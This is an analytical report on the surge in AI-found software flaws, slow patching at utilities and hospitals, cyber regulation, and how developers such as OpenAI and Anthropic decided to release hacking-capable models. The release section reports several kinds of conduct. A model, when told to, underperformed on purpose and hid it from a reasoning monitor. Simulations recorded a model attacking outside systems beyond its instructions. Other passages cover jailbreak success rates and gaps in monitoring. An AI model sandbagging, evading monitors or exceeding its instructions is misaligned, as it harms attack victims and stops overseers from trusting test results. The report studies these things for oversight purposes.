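By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws that year in the public CVE catalogue. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that another tracker had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

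A steady share sounds reassuring, but 1.4% of a doubled total is twice as many exploited flaws:

48,150 × 1.4% ≈ 670

100,222 × 1.4% ≈ 1,400

If AI had mostly added trivial flaws to the catalogue, the share should have fallen.

Other estimates of the growth in exploited flaws range from 37% to almost 100%. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported that Cisco's Talos unit found 105% more published flaws than a year earlier, but only 37% more additions to the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the same list by 27 November, against 224 in 2025, a rise of 45%. Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

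The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is an unreliable statistic. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, deliberately leaves it out because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers. That would have enlarged the catalogue even if nobody had found more flaws. Attackers have also had little time to use flaws published in November, so the share for 2026 may still rise.

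The total number of security fixes can mean little, as Microsoft's monthly releases show. Before June, the company averaged about 100 fixes a month. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Talos knew of three September flaws and one October flaw that attackers had already used. Microsoft also bundles many fixes into each update, so the water company doesn't have to install 1,415 separate updates. In *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (2026), the technology editor James Wilson objects to such totals because flaws differ in how easily attackers can exploit them, and he argues that software makers should disclose more about this.

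### What happened to Anthropic's findings

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, so outsiders can follow some of them from discovery to repair. The table shows the position on 2 November 2026, using figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

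| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Of these, checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers and not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

On these figures, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws they know about (217 of 5,083). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats this as a failure, noting that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

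The true repair rate is probably about three times higher than VulnCheck's figure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had published patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic counts as reported, or 12%, whether or not they had replied to the report. Many of the reports were also only weeks old, and neither figure includes repairs that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft made to their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of the severity of its criticism. But even at 12%, most of the reported flaws remain unpatched.

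Maintainers also dispute how serious the flaws are. According to an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Finders have a reason to rate flaws as more serious, because they get more credit for critical ones, while maintainers with long queues have a reason to rate them as minor. Maintainers usually know better than finders whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, but they do not always know how customers have set up the program.

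The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that many other programs use, have assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner. They rejected 19 and rated six as low severity. These results aren't directly comparable with the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed, because that figure covers only findings that a person had checked, while the scanner sends its reports unchecked to projects that ask for them. Anthropic introduced the scanner because its staff couldn't keep up. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it reported over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

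KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it reported. The comparison is loose, since 15 projects are far easier to deal with than 680, but it suggests that maintainers will act on AI findings if someone else checks them first.

A flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it goes unrepaired, because another model may find it. Anthropic now sees this happening more often and has shortened its disclosure deadlines in response. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic will also begin publishing older serious flaws whose 90 days have run out, after a final 30 days' notice. Operators can therefore expect some flaws to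 become public early in 2027 before a patch exists.

### Which step fails first

Software developers fall behind first in checking vulnerability reports. Operators mostly receive finished patches, and they struggle most with testing and installing them. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites figures from the security firm Rapid7 showing that most exploitation begins long before then.

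The same delay in installing patches becomes more dangerous as the number of patches grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 patches a month apply to the water company's machines and that the company installs each one three months after its release. At any moment it has 20 × 3 = 60 unpatched known flaws. If the number of patches doubles and the delay stays the same, it has 120. To get back to 60, it has to install twice as many patches a month, each within six weeks of its release.

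Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, so somewhere they are using one or two of those 120, which is why ranking is so valuable. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends ranking flaws by evidence of exploitation, exposure to the internet and effect on the business, as well as by severity score. A moderate flaw in the company's remote-login gateway should come before a critical one in a laboratory computer with no network connection. But staff who wait for evidence of exploitation will often be too late, so they need to patch anything that faces the internet without waiting for it.

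Some organisations never finish updating their software. In the first week of September 2026, sensors that imitate vulnerable machines recorded attackers trying to exploit flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to Zero Day Clock. Attackers would have little reason to keep trying if nobody still ran the old software.

Part of the problem is organisational. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer at M&T Bank, said in Kutler and Weldon (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos*, that at most institutions no one is clearly responsible for how quickly flaws get fixed. She recommends that they measure the speed of repair as well as the number of flaws.

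### Why pumps and hospital scanners stay unpatched

Industrial controllers can be harder to patch than office laptops, which can restart over lunch. A pump controller may have to run for months without a break, and patching it can mean stopping part of the plant. The operator may have no spare controller to test the patch on, and the supplier may refuse to support equipment whose software has been changed without its approval. Controllers also last for decades, so the supplier may have stopped writing patches or gone out of business. In a chemical plant, engineers may have to repeat safety checks after a change.

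Hospitals have a different problem because the manufacturer usually controls the software in a scanner or infusion pump. The hospital has to wait for the manufacturer to write and test a patch, then find a time when no patient needs the machine. Regulation gets more blame for these delays than it deserves, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't need to review changes that only strengthen a device's cybersecurity. Since 2023, US law has also required makers of new connected devices to plan for patches, but hospitals still use many older devices.

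Under its new policy, Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with the supplier for publishing flaws in software that is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure. This protects operators from early publication, but not from an attacker who finds the flaw independently.

Operators have to protect such equipment by isolating it. They can place an old controller behind a device that passes only the few commands it needs, or use a one-way link that lets readings out and nothing in. This works only if the barrier has no forgotten gaps, such as a modem a contractor installed for remote maintenance. AI may help defenders look for those gaps. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, describes a programme with 11 firms that brings Claude to defenders of industrial systems. The programme started only in October, so it has little track record.

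### The NCSC's warning and CISA's deadlines

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the UK's NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) details the advice. The NCSC says cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. It thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of UK company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

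The NCSC wants organisations to start with their internet-facing systems. They should disconnect any that don't need to be online and patch the rest within hours. If they can't scan, patch or monitor an old internet-facing system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and assume in the meantime that someone may already have broken in. They should then strengthen logins, test backups and practise responding to incidents across the rest of the organisation.

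The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new. Patching within hours is the hard part, because it leaves almost no time for testing. That risk is reasonable for a remote-login gateway, particularly if the company has two and can patch one while the other keeps working. It would not be reasonable for the pump controllers, where a bad patch could cut off the water.

A directive CISA issued in November 2021 gave federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix flaws newly added to its list of those being exploited, and six months for flaws with CVE numbers from before 2021. CISA can shorten these deadlines, and in July 2025 it allowed one day for a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment. Private operators don't have to follow the directive, though CISA urges them to use the list. Two weeks is much better than the typical three months, but the two weeks start only when CISA lists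 a flaw, and by then attackers are already using it.

### What bank supervisors have done

Banks have received more official attention than most operators because one bank's failure can spread to others. In the United States, the Treasury Secretary and the then chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in May that the Fed would consider how to supervise these new capabilities. In the UK, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, argued that separate national approaches can't work for such interconnected banks. American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* reports that Australia's banking supervisor, APRA, warned that safeguards were not advancing as quickly as AI.

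Supervisors' older rules and tests may protect customers more than these meetings and warnings. Since March 2025, UK banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to important services within limits they set in advance. In 2024, the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, tested how 109 banks would recover from a hypothetical attack that had damaged their core databases. APRA requires banks to report a serious security weakness within ten business days if they can't fix it promptly, so it can learn of a problem before an attacker uses it. All three measures would still be useful against a kind of attack that nobody had foreseen.

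### Legal duties and attacks that take hours

Operators' legal duties mostly fall into two groups, protecting their systems and reporting serious incidents.

| Rule | Who it covers | Patching deadline | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Energy, water, health, transport and other sectors | None fixed; protection must suit the risk | Early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, fuller notice within 72 |
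| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Each firm sets its own | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, normally within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK), as introduced in November 2025 | Essential services, data centres, many IT suppliers | None fixed | First notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 |
| CIP standards (North American power grid) | Owners and operators of the more important grid systems | 35 days to assess a patch, then 35 to install it or plan another protection | 1 hour after deciding that an incident is reportable |
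| Incident rule for US banks | Banks and their service providers | None | 36 hours after a bank decides that an incident is serious enough |

US rules vary widely between sectors. Hospitals have up to 60 days to report a large breach of patient data. Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people need to review their risk assessments only every five years, although the NCSC now considers a year-old assessment probably out of date. A 2022 law creates a general 72-hour reporting duty across critical infrastructure, but CISA must put it into effect through a detailed rule.

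GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to cross AISI's simulated network. A report filed at a 24-hour deadline would arrive after such an attack had finished, and the 24 hours begin only when somebody notices the attack. Reporting is still worthwhile because it can warn the next victim. It helps less against a campaign as fast as the login-theft operation Google described, which took under six hours to build and launch.

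The patching deadlines fit the threat less well, because a grid operator can comply with the CIP standards and leave a known flaw open for 70 days, while most exploitation starts in the first seven days. Cutting every deadline to a day would be a mistake because operators would install untested patches on equipment that must not stop. A short deadline to patch or disconnect makes sense for internet-facing machines. For the systems behind them, regulators could instead require operators to show in an exercise that they can detect and isolate an intruder within hours. DORA already requires selected financial firms to undergo realistic attack tests, but usually only every three years. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in four to seven months, so a firm could pass its test and then face several generations of stronger attackers before its next test.

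### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

For now, attackers seem to have the easier task. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well with such signals. A defender's AI often can't tell that it has succeeded, and someone has to weigh each of its actions and answer for them. Martin reported Chismon's view that making autonomous defence safe enough to use remains an unsolved problem. He suggests judging each automated action by its reach, its likely effects and whether staff can reverse it. By that test, staff could let an AI disconnect a suspicious laptop long before they let it close a valve.

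The harm so far is smaller than this argument suggests. Software makers issued record numbers of patches over the summer, but by late September observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In July, a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. At the usual exploitation rate of 1.4%, the expected number is about six, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in twenty. This is mild evidence that responsible reporting works, or that these flaws were less useful to attackers. However, the NCSC has more recently reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

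Defenders have better prospects in the long run because repairs last. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Many may have been minor, and few companies have Anthropic's resources, but the contrast with 629 patched open-source flaws suggests that repair is much faster when the finder also controls the code.

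Attackers would adapt. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still make a difference, such as using insiders and attacking physical equipment. Both dangers are familiar to utilities, and better software does little to stop an employee from selling her login.

The balance between attack and defence will probably vary more between products than over time. Browsers and phones update themselves within days, so AI should make them safer fairly soon. A pump controller becomes less safe, because AI makes its flaws easier to find while patches arrive as slowly as before, or never. Until the water company replaces such controllers, its best investment is the barrier in front of them and staff who can run the pumps by hand.

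## Deciding whether to release

Developers release models without waiting for water companies to replace their old pump controllers. Test results inform the decision to release, but someone at the developer still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for what the model can do.

### From a test score to a signature

Large developers follow roughly the same steps. They set a capability threshold in advance, and if a model crosses it, the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Staff judge whether those safeguards are enough, and an executive approves or refuses the release.

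OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Protections against misuse before release, protections against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use, and security controls |
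| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of managers, reviews a report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and may do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

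The framework's wording leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no number for how much risk may remain. The halt at Critical lasts until OpenAI itself has specified a standard, which it doesn't have to publish.

OpenAI also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A hundred blackouts costing £100 million each would total £10 billion, well below the financial threshold. OpenAI says its safeguards address smaller harms too, but a model could pass this test and still fail any standard that a water regulator would set. OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently, so a regulator should ask which document a claim of compliance refers to.

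The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left even more open. It listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, with staged release as a possible response, but set no threshold that would trigger particular safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework did have a cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", and the company has to decide what counts as severe. Developers revise these documents often, so an assessor should use the text in force on the day of release.

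### Anthropic's two decisions

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April. In June it released Fable 5, which is built on a slightly stronger model. Safeguards had improved in between, so the two decisions are consistent if the rule is to release a model once its safeguards are strong enough for its abilities.

This is a sensible rule, but outsiders can check whether a company follows it only if the company sets a pass mark in advance. In June, for example, Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale a week after writing that it knew of no safeguards that were strong enough. The final test results may have arrived that week, or the company may have lowered its standard, and outsiders can't tell which from the two announcements.

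### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The complaint was about protections against the model acting harmfully on its own, which the framework requires before a High model is used internally at large scale.

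OpenAI replied that this requirement applies only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. It said its tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous. The critics answered that OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes.

The critics have the better reading of the framework. It mentions autonomy when it describes the risk, but its list of required safeguards does not make autonomy a condition. Elsewhere, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misconduct for any model rated High or Critical, but in the same document, one way to meet this requirement is to prove that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could therefore have made its argument in such a report, and the dispute would have been about whether its substitute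 tests were good enough.

OpenAI also had time to fix the wording. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. A company that interprets its own rule after a release will usually conclude that it complied, which is one reason legislators have taken an interest in these documents.

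### How OpenAI decided on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. It paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls but let other work on the model continue. On 18 August, OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

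The strongest evidence for the rating came from tests on real software, in which experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra needed 29 hours to break out of a browser. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

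OpenAI used its discretion cautiously in rating Astra above High. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to keep Astra at High could have done so on these grounds.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it still described the revision as future work. The September announcement explains which dangers the safeguards have to cover, but gives no measurable standard and mentions no revised framework. OpenAI may have written a standard internally, but the public would have no way to compare Astra with it.

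OpenAI did add substantial protections:

- It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better, and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.
- It expanded the monitoring of those accounts, so that an attack split over several conversations is easier to spot.
- It introduced a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or stop a task that seems to go beyond the user's instructions.
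- It encrypted stored copies of the model and isolated its research systems more strictly.

These measures are expensive. In OpenAI's research systems, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

OpenAI discloses gaps in the new monitor. It runs alongside the task, so harm can happen before it reacts. For some requests from customers' own software, it can't link a task's steps or pause the task. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told it to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught under 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra does this in ordinary use without being told to, but test results are a weaker basis for a release decision if a model could fake them.

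In the staged release, ordinary customers got Astra with full cyber safeguards, while a small group of testers got access for advanced security work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit with the standard safeguards and 92% with the reduced safeguards planned for Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue users do not have the reduced safeguards yet.

### What the 91.5% figure measures

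OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card confirms both numbers, and their 95% confidence intervals (88.4–94.4% and 53.9–64.1%) are much too far apart for the difference to be due to chance.

The test used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get past OpenAI's earlier models. Prompts chosen because they beat older models make those models look bad, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them. Astra still did worst on cyber prompts, while it refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts about biology and violence.

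The figure also covers only the model's own refusals, because OpenAI switched off the classifiers and other production safeguards. It therefore understates the protection on the product customers use. But 91.5% alone would be poor protection against a persistent attacker. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten prompts would give a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

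The evidence on the complete product is more relevant but less precise. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden help without making the model less capable, and found none. They could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company added protections against them and continued testing. It doesn't report the cost or time per jailbreak, so a regulator can't tell whether a criminal group would need a day or a year to find the next one.

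### What outsiders could check

| Question | OpenAI's evidence | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is Astra without safeguards? | Exploits against a browser and an operating system | Irregular's tests before release, AISI's cyber range afterwards |
| Do the safeguards stop misuse? | 91.5% refusals, automated searches for jailbreaks | Tests by four firms that the system card doesn't name |
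| Does Astra stay within its instructions? | No attacks on bait systems, against 55% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulations by AISI, three days of tests by the non-profit Apollo Research |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A public summary of an internal report | None published |

The third row shows the value of a second tester. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked systems placed near its task as bait. In AISI's simulations, it took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Both results can be right because the situations differed, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have been too confident.

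Outsiders had less evidence about misuse, which matters more for a criminal attack on a water company. OpenAI's leadership relied on the full internal report to decide that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company withholds part of that report because it could help attackers. That is a fair reason not to publish the withheld part, but it doesn't justify keeping it from a government tester. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a partial remedy, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. These assessments started too late to influence Astra's release.

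### A safety case for cyber misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written them for decades. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case must include the reasons the results justify the decision, so a reader can look for the weakest step in the argument.

OpenAI's internal report on safeguards has similar elements. For cyber misuse of Astra, the company considered three possible disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems costing billions.

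A regulator might want a case for a smaller claim. In the earlier invented example, the regulator tolerated £20 million a year of added harm from criminals attacking water companies, so at most 6.7% of the criminals' attempts could get past the safeguards. A developer could argue as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The case covers the attackers and methods that matter | Review by water engineers and investigators of real attacks | An attack by a route that nobody listed |
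| With the model's help, at most 4% of attacks that get past the safeguards succeed | Safeguards-off tests on networks with active defenders | Better supporting software, or a larger budget |
| Refusals and classifiers stop 90% of attempts | Outside tests of the final product on long tasks, with the cost of each success | A universal jailbreak |
| Monitoring stops half of the remaining attempts before they do harm | Unannounced drills, timed from the first request to the ban | Attacks that finish within hours |
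| Vetted users and thieves add almost nothing | Drills with stolen logins, outside tests of the developer's security | A leaked account or a stolen copy of the model |

If the third and fourth claims hold, 5% of attempts get through (10% × 50%), which is within the limit and means £15 million of added harm a year. But if the jailbreak that gets past the classifiers also hides the attack from the monitors, 10% get through and the added harm is £30 million. The case then fails even though each safeguard passed its own test, so testers need to attack all the layers together.

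Some of the evidence in the table is easy to collect. OpenAI suggests measuring how long the company takes to fix a new jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. Neither measurement requires the regulator to understand how the model works.

The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes them and wants a particular answer. A long, well-organised document can make a guess look like a finding, and the 4% in this example is a guess. The regulator should pay an independent team to argue that the model is unsafe, and give it all the evidence. If nobody can support one of the numbers, the developer can still release the model to a smaller group while it collects evidence for that number.

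### When to reopen the decision

A safety case describes one model, one set of safeguards and one moment. OpenAI already promises to reassess when a change makes its earlier reports inapplicable, or when it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working. More specific triggers would leave less room for argument:

- A new model, or a new way to use an old one. Better tools or a larger budget can raise a model's success rate without any new training. GPT-6.2 Astra also crossed AISI's hardest range for well under half the cost of GPT-6 Astra, so even a modest update can change how many attacks a gang can afford.
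- A serious jailbreak. The developer should recalculate the share of attempts that get through, using the new jailbreak instead of the old average. For a jailbreak rated high or critical, it should restrict the affected abilities until outsiders have tested the fix.
- An open-weight model of similar ability. The closed model then adds less to what attackers can already do, so the developer may be able to relax blocks that mostly hinder defenders. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It also has to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.
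- A real attack. If criminals used the model, investigators can see which claim in the case was wrong. An attack with another company's model matters too, because it can show that the estimates of success or damage were too low.

The case should also have an expiry date, since a jailbreak can circulate privately for months without triggering any of these. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so three months is a reasonable limit.

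## What current law requires

No law in the United States, the European Union, the UK or China requires a developer to keep the cyber risk from a model below a stated figure. A regulator who wanted a safety case covering attacks on water companies would mostly have to rely on developers to provide it voluntarily. The table lists what each jurisdiction requires.

| | Models covered | What the developer must test or publish | Who checks | Can a release be stopped? |
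|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Those the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates | Nothing; early government access is voluntary | CAISI and the security agencies | Not under the June order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| California | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, report on each new model, serious incidents | State attorney general, afterwards | No |
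| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | Much the same | New office in the state's financial regulator | No |
| European Union | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | European Commission | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| UK | None | Nothing | AISI, by agreement | No |
| China | Public AI services able to influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, mainly over content |

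Operations are the arithmetic steps in a model's training, a rough measure of how much computing went into it.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, using a threshold set by a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

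The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, not the public release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April. Government testers could start on 30 January, but the order doesn't reserve any time for them in March, when the partners might be reporting problems.

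Measuring cyber ability directly makes more sense than counting training operations, because a developer can improve a model's hacking with better tools or more specialised training. But outsiders can't tell where the threshold lies or whether a model on sale was above it. It's reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train on them, but there seems to be less reason to keep the threshold secret.

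The order states that its framework must not be read as creating a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. However, the exclusion covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

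The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other weaknesses. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, even though it tells CISA to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

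### What agencies have built since

A White House official said the framework was complete by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House then decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials went through it with companies on 4 August, and that companies they hadn't invited still did not know what it contained.

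By September the secrecy itself was in dispute. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the group Protect Democracy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left and right that wanted the document published, and said the preview had largely left out open-source developers. That omission matters for cybersecurity because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

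The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently didn't stop OpenAI from giving AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But a foreign regulator that depends on AISI's results can't be sure that AISI will get the next model.

CAISI does much of the testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, which did not provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials then told CAISI to pause its public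 reports while agencies carried out the June order. The US government therefore probably knows far more about these models than it did a year ago, but a water company's board may know less than it would have under the old arrangements.

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws called Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It is meant to collect findings from government and industry, identify the critical ones and coordinate repairs. It doesn't require anyone to fix the flaws, and at launch the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

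In August, CISA and the Treasury added a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps with validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Software maintainers fall behind first on checking reports, so the tool addresses a bottleneck. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, but they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

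A central store of unrepaired flaws would also be a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Companies are also concerned because the order doesn't protect what they submit from freedom-of-information requests or from use against them in later enforcement. Latham & Watkins advises them to consider this before sharing anything.

### The power used against Anthropic

US export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Normally the department writes a public rule, which takes months. It can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The June order against Anthropic was such a letter.

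The department had used this tool fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it named no particular buyer and instead covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had previously enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

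The restriction on foreigners inside the country relies on the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a French citizen, the law can treat this as an export to France. So whether the letter was lawful depends largely on whether Anthropic "releases" its technology when a customer types a question and gets an answer.

Rozenshtein separates three things the department might control:

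- The weights are the easiest case, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on them would mostly affect the company's own foreign staff.
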